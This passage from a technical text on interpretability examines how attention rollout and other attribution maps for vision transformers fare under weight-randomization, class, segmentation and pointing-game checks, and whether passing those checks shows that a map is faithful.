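No attention is computed after the last layer, so that layer's value matrix, output projection and MLP have no effect on the map, and neither does the classifier head. Of the last layer's queries, only the one for [CLS] affects the map, because rollout uses only the [CLS] row.

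Methods that use more of the network respond to more of its weights. The gradient in gradient-weighted rollout passes through the head, the MLPs and the values. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, use the values and the head in a different way. In each layer, their method (DAAM) gives patch j the score

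a_j × Σ_d max(c_d, 0) × v_jd,

where a_j is the [CLS] token's attention to the patch, v_jd is entry d of the patch's value vector, and c_d estimates how strongly that entry raises the class score. The final map adds up the scores from all layers.

| Part re-initialized alone | Rollout | Gradient-weighted rollout | DAAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Last layer's values, output projection and MLP | No change | Can change | Can change |
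| Last layer's queries and keys | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Any earlier layer | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Randomizing the weights may change a map very little, even when the map depends on them. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sums in the DAAM formula are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2. The scores are then 0.60, 0.24 and 0.12. If a random head changes the sums to 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, the scores become 0.54, 0.33 and 0.10. The patches keep their order because the same attention weights multiply both sets of sums.

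For self-supervised models without a head, Liao and colleagues derive the c values by comparing the image's [CLS] vector with stored vectors of similar images. Anyone who randomizes such a model also has to recompute the stored vectors, because otherwise the method would compare vectors from two different networks.

### Why a cascade reaches rollout slowly

The first step of a cascade randomizes only the classification head, which rollout does not use, so the correlation between the old and new rollout maps is exactly 1. This step does not test whether rollout depends on the rest of the network.

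The second step usually replaces the last layer. Let P be the rollout product of all the layers below it, and let w be the [CLS] row of the last layer's averaged attention. The rollout row is

½ × wP + ½ × (the [CLS] row of P).

The second term doesn't involve the last layer, so half of the total score stays the same no matter how the tester re-initializes that layer. The first term is a weighted average of the rows of P, so it can change only as much as those rows differ from one another.

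The two-layer example from the beginning shows the effect. Here, uniform attention means that every token attends equally to all three tokens.

| Network | [CLS] | Patch a | Patch b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers trained | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Layer 2 replaced by uniform attention | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Both layers replaced by uniform attention | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Patch a still ranks first after all of the last layer's weights are randomized. It stops ranking above the other patches only when layer 1's attention weights are randomized too.

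In deeper networks, randomizing the last layer can change the map even less. A new last layer can move a share of the total score no larger than half the Dobrushin coefficient of P. If the lower layers of a vision transformer had a coefficient as small as in Biccari and colleagues' 11-layer models, replacing the last layer's attention could move at most about 0.04% of the score. The rows of P may differ more in a real vision transformer, but the formula still biases the maps from the early steps of a cascade towards similarity with the original.

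This is a version of Binder and colleagues' point that top-down randomization leaves trained layers in place. Starting the randomization at the input would avoid the delay, because randomized patch embeddings change the tokens that every later layer receives.

### A random network can produce a flat map

In the simplest model of a fully random network, every token attends equally to all n tokens. Let U be the matrix with 1/n in every entry. Each layer then contributes A = ½I + ½U. Since U × U = U, multiplying two layers gives ¼I + ¾U, and multiplying L of them gives

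Aᴸ = 2⁻ᴸI + (1 − 2⁻ᴸ)U.

Every patch therefore gets the same score, (1 − 2⁻ᴸ)/n. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about 0.0051. The [CLS] token's own entry is slightly larger but is not shown in the heatmap.

Whether this counts as passing the test depends on the similarity measure. One common choice is the cosine, which multiplies two maps patch by patch, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both maps. If r₁ to r_m are the scores of a trained map over m patches, its cosine with a flat map is

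Σⱼ rⱼ / √(m × Σⱼ rⱼ²) = 1 / √(1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the trained scores divided by their mean. At a CV of 0.5, the cosine is 0.89. At 0.1 it is 0.995. The random map may contain no trace of the trained one and still look almost identical by this measure, just because both maps consist of positive numbers of similar size.

Rank correlation can be strongly negative even when cosine similarity is close to 1. For example, if a trained map has scores of 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, and a random map has the same scores in reverse order, the cosine similarity is 0.98 but the rank correlation is −1. The two heatmaps would look like opposites, because software normally stretches each map's scores over the full range of colours.

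Rank correlation is closer to what the viewer sees, but when a map is almost flat, its ranks depend on tiny differences that may be little more than noise. Binder and colleagues showed that noise lowers similarity. A near-zero rank correlation could therefore mean that the trained map had a strong pattern that disappeared, or a weak one that never meant much. Reporting each map's CV alongside the correlation would separate the two cases.

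### The initialization matters

Real random networks don't attend exactly equally, and the size of their random weights decides how close they come. Suppose the inputs to W_Q and W_K are independent with variance 1, the token vectors have D entries, and the random weights have standard deviation σ. Each entry of a query or key is then a sum of D terms and has variance Dσ². The dot product of a query and a key with d entries has variance d(Dσ²)². After division by √d, the standard deviation of the attention scores that enter the softmax is

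Dσ².

The head size d cancels out. For ViT-Base, where D = 768 and d = 64, two ordinary ways of drawing random weights give very different results. Kaiming normal initialization sets σ² to 2/D, which keeps signals from fading in networks with ReLU units.

| Initialization | σ | Spread of scores before softmax | Attention to a token two standard deviations above average, relative to an average token |
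|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with σ = 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.31 | 1.8 times |
| Kaiming normal | 0.051 | 2.0 | 55 times |

With the smaller weights, attention is fairly even within each head, and more even after rollout averages the twelve heads. With Kaiming weights, each head concentrates on a few tokens, and the random map can be patchy. The same trained model could therefore get a high cosine under one initialization and a low one under the other, even though its map depends on training equally in both cases.

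These figures are rough. Patches in a photograph resemble one another, which brings their scores closer together. Testers also often keep the trained normalization weights, and if those double the magnitude of the input vectors, the spread of the scores quadruples because both the query and the key double.

### A medical model without a [CLS] token

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, ran the check on a very small transformer for medical images, with two layers, about 250,000 parameters and 196 patches. Unlike ViT-Base, it has no [CLS] token or position embeddings, and it classifies an image by averaging evidence over all patches. Angelakis compared maps from a trained model with maps from a fully randomized one, using four images from each of seven datasets. Because there is no [CLS] row, both versions of rollout average the rows of all the final tokens.

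| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| The model's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top patches. Gradient-weighted rollout's maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity that rounded to 1.000, but their rank correlation and overlap showed that little of the original pattern survived. Angelakis concludes that cosine is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores, which fits the calculation above. If the randomized model's map was flat, a cosine that rounds to 1.000 means the trained map's standard deviation was at most about 3% of its mean.

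The missing [CLS] token may explain why the gradient-weighted maps were so flat. Gradient-weighted rollout starts from the identity matrix and adds attention multiplied by gradients. When the heatmap comes from the [CLS] row alone, the identity contributes only to the [CLS] entry, which the heatmap drops. When the heatmap is an average over all patch rows, the identity adds the same constant to every patch. The gradients are probably small, since the model averages over 196 patches and changing what one token receives has little effect on the logit. A small pattern on top of a large constant would produce the observed high cosine similarity and low rank correlation.

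Gradient-weighted rollout had the best deletion and insertion scores of the methods tested on this model. Angelakis advises caution about these scores because the method's cosine is close to 1. The cosine alone is a weak reason to doubt them, since deletion and insertion use only the order of the patches, and that order did change.

Plain rollout's maps changed the least of the six methods, with the highest rank correlation and the highest overlap. An overlap of 0.259 means that about five of the top 20 patches stayed in the top 20, where chance would give two. Most of the ranking changed, but part of it seems not to depend on training.

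The images themselves are a likely source of these correlations. Without position embeddings, two identical patches have identical token vectors in every layer, whatever the weights are, so each model, trained or random, must give them equal rollout scores. Medical images often contain large uniform backgrounds, so both maps may divide the image into the same regions. The rank correlation is then positive if both models score the background lower than the rest and negative if they score it in opposite ways, which could explain the negative values in the table. This pattern resembles the shared black pixels that Sundararajan and Taly found in MNIST.

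The evidence is thin because the paper uses only 28 maps per method and does not state the initialization. The results also do not support some of the interpretation. Angelakis describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures. This is true for cosine and for divergence between the maps, but its rank correlation and top-patch overlap are the second highest of the six methods.

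### A larger test on ViT-Base

*Playing the network backward* uses a larger sample and a standard model, running a cascade on an ImageNet-trained ViT-Base with 565 test images from 50 classes. It draws the replacement weights from a Kaiming normal distribution and reports the similarity of the maps at the end of the cascade. The table gives the rank correlation of absolute scores and the HOG correlation.

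| Method | Rank correlation | HOG correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.120 | 0.153 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | −0.175 | 0.150 |
| Gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| The paper's version of LRP | 0.454 | 0.469 |

Rollout maps change a lot when the weights are randomized. Their rank correlation with the original maps is small, close to the 0.158 in the medical study and well below that of Integrated Gradients. Adding class gradients brings the correlation to about zero. On these figures, rollout isn't merely detecting edges in the image.

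However, "full randomization" doesn't cover the weights that rollout depends on most directly. According to the protocol and the table's caption, the query, key and value weights keep their trained values in every layer, as do the normalization weights, the position embeddings and the starting [CLS] vector. The cascade replaces the patch embedding, output projections, MLPs and head. But according to another passage in the same appendix, the cascade for attribution maps also re-initializes the last layer's query, key and value weights, and only a separate cascade leaves them trained. The protocol and the caption agree, so their version is more likely, but the numbers could come from either test.

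If the protocol is right, the [CLS] query in the first layer is exactly the same before and after randomization, because everything that determines it is still trained. The first layer's keys also include the trained position embeddings. If [CLS] has learned to attend to the centre of the image, for example, some of that bias could carry over and account for part of the 0.120. Comparing the trained model's map for one photograph with the random model's map for another would help to test this, because using different photographs would remove similarity due to image content but not similarity due to a centre bias.

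Keeping trained attention weights should generally make maps more alike, so rollout's low correlation is still good evidence that it depends on other trained parts of the network. But this result doesn't show what happens when the attention weights are random. The gap is easy to miss because some software stores the query, key and value matrices as one packed parameter, and code that searches a model for ordinary linear layers may skip it.

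The correlation of −0.175 for Chefer and colleagues' earlier method means that regions the trained model ranked high tend to rank low in the randomized model. The two maps are still related, so this isn't a better result than −0.009. Something they share, such as the image or the remaining trained weights, must affect both.

The result of the randomization check can depend strongly on the similarity measure, as KernelSHAP shows. This method hides combinations of image segments and estimates each segment's effect on the prediction. The segments come from the image, so their borders appear in both the original and randomized maps regardless of the model. This keeps the HOG correlation at 0.867 even though the ranks change almost completely. Attention maps have a milder version of this problem because their patches form the same grid before and after randomization.

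### The calculation can change more than the map

The paper's own version of LRP has the worst result in the rank column. *Playing the network backward* accepts this as a failure of the map, but examines whether the calculation behind it also stayed the same. It treats a backward attribution method as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, then measures the Hellinger distance between the distributions for the trained and randomized models. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common.

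The distance rose as soon as the cascade replaced the first layer and levelled off near the value for two independently randomized networks, about 0.96 on ViT-Base. The paths had changed almost as much as they could. The map showed little of this change because it adds up all the paths that end at the same pixel.

The two measures were also only weakly related across the 565 images. The correlation between the distance and the similarity of the maps never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. This comparison covers gradient maps and the paper's version of LRP, but not rollout, on three networks with the cascade only partly complete.

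Still, rollout adds up paths in the same way. In the two-layer example, replacing the last layer changed the weight of every path from a patch to the final [CLS] token, but patch a stayed ahead of patch b. A tester who wants to know where rollout loses its sensitivity could compare each layer's attention matrices as well as the final maps. If the matrices changed and their product did not, the multiplication would be at fault. Knowing this would help to repair the method, but wouldn't help someone who has only the map. *Playing the network backward* likewise concludes that a change in the calculation does not make an unchanged map adequate for debugging.

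### Replacing ten layers at random

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five other attribution methods on ViT-Base and the larger ViT-Large. They fine-tuned both pretrained models on pet photographs, re-initialized ten randomly chosen layers, and measured degradation as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. They used 32 images for each of three training runs.

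| Method | Degradation, ViT-Base | Degradation, ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.832 | 0.785 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 0.571 |
| Feature permutation | 0.929 | 0.880 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients at points between the image and several baselines, and feature permutation swaps patches between images and measures the effect on the model's output. All five methods were clearly sensitive to the weights. The study does not include rollout or any other attention map, so its results on vision transformers are only a point of comparison for rollout.

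Even the background level is hard to compare with the other two studies, because taking the absolute value means that a perfectly reversed map counts as no degradation. ViT-Large is also twice as deep as ViT-Base, so ten layers are a smaller part of it, and its slightly lower scores don't show that its maps depend less on training. By contrast, among the convolutional networks in the study, maps from the deeper models degraded more for nearly every method, even though ten layers were a smaller part of those models too.

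Grad-CAM has a separate problem because Cedro and Chlebus compute it from the normalized tokens just before the last MLP. The gradient there is zero for every patch, as in the wafer study, so only the [CLS] gradient weights the channels. When they shuffled the pixels of the input images, the Grad-CAM maps of both transformers changed by 0.000 on their distance measure. This result may reflect where they took the gradient more than any property of the transformers, and it also makes the Grad-CAM degradation scores harder to trust.

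Selecting layers at random would suit rollout better than the first steps of a cascade. If a "layer" is one weight matrix, only five cannot affect rollout: the last value matrix, the last output projection, the two matrices of the last MLP, and the head. Any ten matrices therefore include at least five that can change the map.

### Shuffling the labels instead

Adebayo and colleagues' other test, data randomization, compares a model trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels, so it avoids the choice of initialization. Rollout can pass this test because the labels normally influence the attention weights during training.

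Rollout can pass a label-shuffling test only if training changes the weights that determine attention. In Brocki and colleagues' model, the transformer was frozen and only the head learned from labels. Shuffling the labels would ruin the classifier but leave every rollout map exactly the same. The unchanged maps would be correct for this model, but they couldn't be used to study what the classifier had learned from the labels.

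## Segmentation and pointing tests

The human label in a localization test is either a box around the object or a mask that marks its exact pixels. It records what a person sees in the photograph, so these tests measure plausibility.

### Scoring a map against an object

Segmentation scores measure how well the map traces the object. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the object covers 30 of them. The tester marks every pixel that scores above the map's mean, which gives 40 marked pixels, 24 of them on the object.

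Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the marking and the mask agree. Here they agree on 24 object pixels and 54 background pixels, so the accuracy is 78%. When the object is small, a marking can miss it and still score well, and even marking nothing here would score 70%.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap of two regions by their combined area. For the object it is 24 / (30 + 40 − 24) = 0.52, and for the background it is 54 / 76 = 0.71. The mean IoU (mIoU) is therefore 0.62. Marking nothing would score 0.35.

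Mean average precision (mAP) does not require choosing a single threshold. For each image, the tester lowers the threshold step by step, records what share of the marked pixels lies on the object as more of the object is covered, and averages these shares. The tester then averages the results over all images.

The pointing game looks only at the highest point of the map and counts a hit if that point falls on the object. Its energy-based form uses the whole map. If A⁺(p) is the score of pixel p with negative values set to zero, the result is

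sum of A⁺(p) over the object / sum of A⁺(p) over the image.

A flat map's score equals the object's share of the image area, which is 0.30 in the example. A random point has the same chance of hitting the object. Both baselines rise when the tester uses a bounding box, because the box also includes background.

### Rollout's early lead over Grad-CAM

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues ran segmentation tests with ViT-Base on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with object masks, drawn from 445 categories. All scores are percentages.

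| Map | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Last-layer attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Rollout does not use the class, yet it scored almost 15 points higher in mIoU than Grad-CAM, which is class-specific. It scored 6.5 points lower than the best method, by Chefer and colleagues, but class information seems to explain only part of that gap. Partial LRP, whose maps hardly change with the class, scored 2.5 points higher than rollout. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradients that make their maps class-specific with attention weights, mIoU fell only to 59.88, so most of their method's advantage over rollout remained.

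The choice of layer mattered far more. Their method scored 59.93 when it used only the last layer and 39.06 when it used only a layer near the input. This fits the later finding by Im and colleagues that attention in the early layers of DeiT-Tiny is noisy.

Chefer and colleagues also asked whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. These scores cannot settle that question. mIoU is a poor basis for choosing a method if only the deciding places matter, because a map that marks just a bird's beak misses most of the bird and scores low.

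### Why an object detector scores well

A program that outlines the most prominent object in a photograph, without ever running the classifier, could get nearly full marks on every score above when each photograph has one labelled object. Its outline would stay the same if someone shuffled the rows of the classifier head or replaced every weight with a random number. A method can therefore get high localization scores on such photographs and still fail both the class check and the randomization check.

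A map may score well on segmentation tests without using the photograph at all. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) included a control map with a smooth bright spot in the centre of every image. On ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with masks, where the objects tend to be large and central, this control had the best average precision and IoU of all the maps, including those from the paper's own method. Chefer and colleagues had no such control, so we don't know what a centred spot would have scored on their images, compared with rollout's 55.42.

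Random weights are another useful control. In the DINO paper, Caron and colleagues thresholded attention maps to keep 60% of the total attention and compared the resulting regions with object masks from Pascal VOC 2012. For a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, the IoU was 22.0% with random weights, 27.3% after training with class labels and 45.9% after training with DINO, which uses no labels.

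Training with labels raised the overlap only about five points above that of an untrained network. The model with the best overlap had never seen a class label, so its overlap cannot have come from learning to tell labelled classes apart. Attention sinks could lower such scores and register tokens could raise them again, but we could not tell from either change which object the classifier used as evidence.

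### Four classes in one grid

The grid pointing game exposes what single-object photographs hide. The tester joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and makes one map for each class. The score for class i is the share of the map's positive total that falls in the cell showing class i:

L_i = sum of A⁺ over cell i / sum of A⁺ over all four cells.

Suppose a map puts 60% of its total in the cell with a dog, 20% in the cell with a cat, and 10% each in the cell with a car and the cell with a boat.

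| Map | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Car" | "Boat" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same map for every class | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A map that puts 60% in the right cell each time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A fixed map's four shares sum to 1, so they average 0.25 however the map is distributed. A perfect outline of all four objects and a blank grey map both score 0.25. Counting hits instead of shares gives the same average, since a single highest point can lie in only one of the four cells. With n cells, the average is 1/n. Rollout's map is fixed, so we know its grid score without running the test, provided the test covers every class in each grid.

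Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, ran the test on 500 grids for several class-specific methods. They used only photographs that the model classified correctly with high confidence. Their own method, DAVE, starts from the fact that attention's output can be written as

A(X) × X × W_V × W_O,

where X holds the tokens, A(X) is the attention matrix, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The gradient of this product has one part that treats A(X) as fixed and another that measures how A(X) would change with the input. DAVE keeps only the fixed part and handles the other layers in the same way. It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated, shifted, flipped and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies it by the pixel values.

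Like rollout, DAVE multiplies attention matrices through the layers. But it also includes the value matrices, the MLPs and the classifier head, so its maps can depend on the class.

The table shows its results on an ordinary ViT-Base and on a DINO model with a frozen backbone and a trained classifier head. The box score is the energy-based pointing game with bounding boxes. LeGrad adds up gradients with respect to the attention weights of each layer. All scores are percentages.

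| Map | Grid, ViT-Base | Grid, DINO | Box, ViT-Base | Box, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed map (calculated) | 25 | 25 | varies | varies |
| Input × gradient | 32.67 | 33.28 | 55.33 | 69.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 | 36.98 | 58.51 | 72.15 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 28.96 | 80.06 | 82.26 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 37.49 | 60.75 | 75.98 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | 54.98 | 49.99 | 80.82 | 81.56 |
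| DAVE | 60.19 | 51.33 | 78.60 | 83.38 |

On the DINO model, LeGrad has the second-best box score in the column, about one point behind DAVE, but its grid score is only four points above that of a map that ignores the class. Its maps barely separate the four classes, which the box score alone would not reveal.

The same contrast appears between models. Among the four ordinary transformers that Wróbel and colleagues tested, the four methods at the bottom of the table have their lowest grid scores on DINO, but their box scores there are at or near their highest. DINO's maps therefore cover objects well but distinguish poorly between them. This makes sense because the backbone learned without labels and only the head had to learn the classes.

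The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method. Input × gradient scores 33% on the ordinary ViT-Base and 56% on a B-cos transformer, whose built-in explanation scores 80%. The built-in explanation's box score is only 69%, lower than LeGrad's on ViT-Base, so ranking by box score would again reverse the order of the two.

A map can score below 100% on the grid without being wrong. A transformer can mix information between the cells, and it may use the dog in one cell as evidence for the cat in another, as the two-dog photograph in the *T-TAME* study suggested. This can happen even if it classifies each photograph correctly on its own. The score also discards negative values, so marking the car as evidence against "boat" doesn't raise it. The 25% floor is much easier to interpret, because an average clearly above it requires maps that move towards the right object when the class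 changes, which rollout can't produce. Perturbation measures of class discrimination also test whether the model's output agrees with that movement.

### Rollout's current pointing scores

The 13-method benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues scored the pointing game on 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs. They drew the tightest box around each mask and counted a hit when the attribution map's highest value fell inside it. The *HiLRP* paper, which has the same lead author, added DeiT-Base, which has the same layout as ViT-Base but a different training recipe. HiLRP extends LRP to newer transformers with windowed, merged or linear attention.

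| Map | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.90 |

These scores are weak compared with chance. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61. Rollout scored barely above that on ViT-Base and well below it on DeiT-Base.

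It is hard to say how far below, because the sample size is unclear. *HiLRP* gives 100 images for its table and the benchmark gives 1,000, but most of the scores they both report are identical to two decimal places. The two papers evidently share results, so they are not independent evidence. The margin of error on rollout's 0.64 would be about 0.03 with 1,000 images and about 0.09 with 100. With 100 images, rollout on ViT-Base could not be distinguished from random points. Its 0.48 on DeiT-Base would be below chance with either sample size, assuming the same boxes.

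A score below chance means that the peak tends to fall outside a large central box. Attention sinks are a plausible cause. The pointing game scores only the peak, so a single background patch with an unusually large weight can turn a hit into a miss, even if the rollout map covers the bird fairly well. Im and colleagues had already found that DeiT-Base puts more attention on the background than the smaller DeiT-Tiny.

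Grad-CAM's 0.93 reverses the result from 2020, when rollout beat it easily. The tests differ, and so do the versions of Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the tokens entering the last layer, while Chefer and colleagues applied it to [CLS] attention. Rollout's early lead therefore reflects the [CLS]-attention version of Grad-CAM at least as much as it reflects rollout.

High scores on boxes need as much caution as low ones. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three of the newer transformers, which shows only that its peak always fell inside a large rectangle. The benchmark therefore also reports the energy-based game with exact masks, which cover 18% of the image on average. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60 on the same three models and 0.56 on ViT-Base. No method put more than 60% of its total attribution on the object in any model. Nishankar and colleagues prefer this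 measure but did not compute it for rollout, so their evidence against rollout's localization comes from the weaker test.

Rollout did lead the benchmark on stability. The test disturbs the image slightly three times and records the largest relative change in the map. Rollout's change on ViT-Base was 0.090, compared with 0.186 for RISE, the next most stable method, and 1.939 for Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to nearly flat maps. Sparseness is near 0 for an even map and near 1 for a concentrated one, and Rollout scored 0.126. Only RISE scored lower. A completely blank map would be perfectly stable, so stability counts in a method's favor only if its maps are also informative.

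A method can also score well on pointing tests when its calculation is broken. LRP's relevance scores are supposed to add up to the logit they explain. In the *HiLRP* paper, Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers without adding rules for the layers that merge or reduce tokens. The relevance scores added up to 3.08 times the logit on one model and to zero on the other four. The highest point of the map still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images, because scores that sum to zero still have a highest point. HiLRP's relevance scores also missed the target, adding up to between 0.13 and 0.77 times the logit on the same models. Reporting this sum next to the pointing score makes the shortfall visible.

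### Localization beside pixel flipping

*Playing the network backward* gives the most useful current comparison for rollout, because it uses exact masks and reports a perturbation test on the same 565 ImageNet-S photographs. Its mask share is the energy-based score computed with absolute values, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. The perturbation test, pixel flipping, replaces deleted pixels with the image's mean colour and tracks the target logit. The score below is the average logit over the first 20% of the removal, so lower is better.

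| Map on ViT-Base | Mask share | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 |
| Rollout | 0.447 | 0.565 | 8.06 |
| DAVE | 0.491 | 0.717 | 7.37 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.533 | 0.743 | 7.62 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | 0.615 | 0.878 | 7.60 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 |
| The paper's version of LRP, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 |

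Rollout ranks near the bottom in every column, even though the weight on its residual connection was tuned on 50 other photographs. Of the four weights tried, the highest, 0.75, gave the best results on both localization and perturbation. Giving the identity matrix more weight reduces the mixing between patches.

Adding class gradients to rollout raised the mask share from 0.447 to 0.533 and the pointing score from 0.565 to 0.743, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for either measure. The gradients helped even though each photograph had only one target object. Part of the benefit may be unrelated to distinguishing classes, because the gradients also reduce the weight of attention that has little effect on any logit, such as attention to a sink.

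Rollout looks better when the perturbation is coarser. Another of the paper's tests removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels, starting with those that have the highest total score. Rollout scored 5.25 on this test, better than DAVE (5.39), Integrated Gradients (5.71) and the gradient (6.03), with lower again being better. Rollout gives each patch a single score, so it cannot rank the pixels inside a patch, but this matters less when the test removes larger squares.

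The study reports no baseline for the mask shares. A flat map would score the average area of the masks, which was 18% in the 13-method benchmark but may be larger here. The plain gradient scored 0.30 on ViT-Base in that benchmark and 0.41 in this study, possibly because these photographs show larger objects. Rollout's 0.447 is about two and a half times the benchmark's 18%, but its advantage over a flat map in this study is unknown and may be smaller.

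DAVE also lost its lead, ranking well below AttnLRP and Chefer and colleagues' earlier method on mask share. It had ranked close to or ahead of both on Wróbel and colleagues' tests of the same architecture. The difference may come partly from how negative scores are treated, since Wróbel and colleagues drop them and *Playing the network backward* makes them positive. A signed map that marks the background as evidence against the class would lose no mask share if its negative scores were dropped, but would lose a lot if they were made positive.

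A map's resolution can affect its pointing score. KernelSHAP scores whole image segments, so its highest "point" is a whole region, and the scoring counted a hit if any pixel in that region touched the mask. When the paper instead drew one pixel at random from the region, KernelSHAP's score fell from 0.961 to below 0.855, the score of a smoothed version of the paper's own method. LRP-γ, another variant of LRP, then became the best of the existing methods. Patch maps such as rollout would get a smaller advantage of the same kind if enlarged without smoothing.

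The paper's version of LRP was tuned twice, once for localization and once for perturbation. Tuning for localization gave a mask share of 0.711 and a pixel-flipping score of 7.48 (lower is better), compared with 0.549 and 6.78 when tuning for perturbation. Tuning can therefore make the same method's maps fit the object better while making them worse at finding the pixels whose removal lowers the logit. This bears on whether localization can be used to judge faithfulness.

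*Playing the network backward* also used 2,293 test photographs from Pascal VOC, testing each labelled class in a photograph separately, for a total of 2,743 photograph-class pairs. Mask shares were lower than on ImageNet-S. The share fell from 0.615 to 0.413 for Chefer and colleagues' earlier method and from 0.711 to 0.459 for the paper's own method. Some of the drop could be due to smaller objects and to matching each VOC class to a single ImageNet class, such as "horse" to "sorrel".

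The grid calculation also applies to natural scenes like these. If the masks for a horse and a dog do not overlap, a fixed map's shares in the two masks add up to at most 1, so its average over the two questions cannot exceed 0.5. A class-specific map could score close to 1 on both. However, most of the VOC photographs contributed only one question, so an average over the whole collection would still mostly measure how well a map finds the single labelled object.

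## Whether the checks tell us that a map is faithful

The class, randomization and localization checks don't directly measure whether a map shows what drives the model's output, so a map can pass all three without being faithful. A failure can be more informative, but its meaning depends on the claim the map is meant to support.

### Maps that pass and explain nothing

A map can pass a randomization check and a class check even if its scores have nothing to do with the photograph. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the model's weights and the name of the target class, then gives each of the 196 patches a random score. Changing the class or a single weight changes the seed, and with it the whole map. The rank correlation between two such maps averages zero and rarely goes beyond 0.15 in either direction. The program therefore does almost perfectly on the randomization check,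 as Binder and colleagues proved for noise in general. It also passes any class check that measures only whether the map changes.

The noise would fail stricter class checks. It would average 25% on the four-photograph grid, the same as rollout, and score about zero on Brocki and colleagues' measure of class discrimination, which tests the maps against the model's output.

Localization tests have a different weakness, because a program that outlines objects can do well on them without running the classifier. A segmentation model that outlines whichever animal someone asks for would do well even on the grid, though it would still fail the randomization check.

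A program that combines the two tricks can pass every check. It returns the segmentation mask for the class if the classifier has its trained weights, and random scores otherwise. Its map changes correctly with the class, turns into noise when the weights are randomized, and fits the object. It might also do well on a deletion test, since removing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" in any classifier that relies on the dog. We would notice the problem only with a classifier that relies on something other than the dog.

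An explanation method can include a step designed to pass a check. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, add "competition for pixels" to existing methods. They make a map for every possible label and use a competition between the labels to remove less relevant pixels. They give some theoretical support for this step, so it has a justification besides passing the checks. Still, if researchers choose a step because it helps a method pass, the pass is weaker evidence of faithfulness.

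### Maps that fail because they are faithful

A faithful map should fail a localization test for the classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them. If 90% of the "cow" logit comes from the grass, only about 10% of a faithful map's total is on the cow, and its highest point is outside the animal.

Chen and Nordling (2026) mention a similar real case in *Explaining RhythmFormer*. The maps of a model that estimates people's pulse from video of their faces showed that it sometimes responded to red clothing. A developer who judged those maps by how well they covered the face would have scored them lower for highlighting the clothing, even though this revealed a real fault in the model.

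A low localization score shows only that the map doesn't outline the object. It counts against the map's faithfulness only if we have separate evidence that the model relies on the object.

### Which failures are decisive

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomization check the "bare minimum requirement" for an explanation method. If a map stays exactly the same when we replace every weight, it can't show anything the model learned, so it can't support the routing reading of attention maps or any claim about the prediction. But if we replace only the classifier head, we should expect the rollout map to stay the same under the routing reading.

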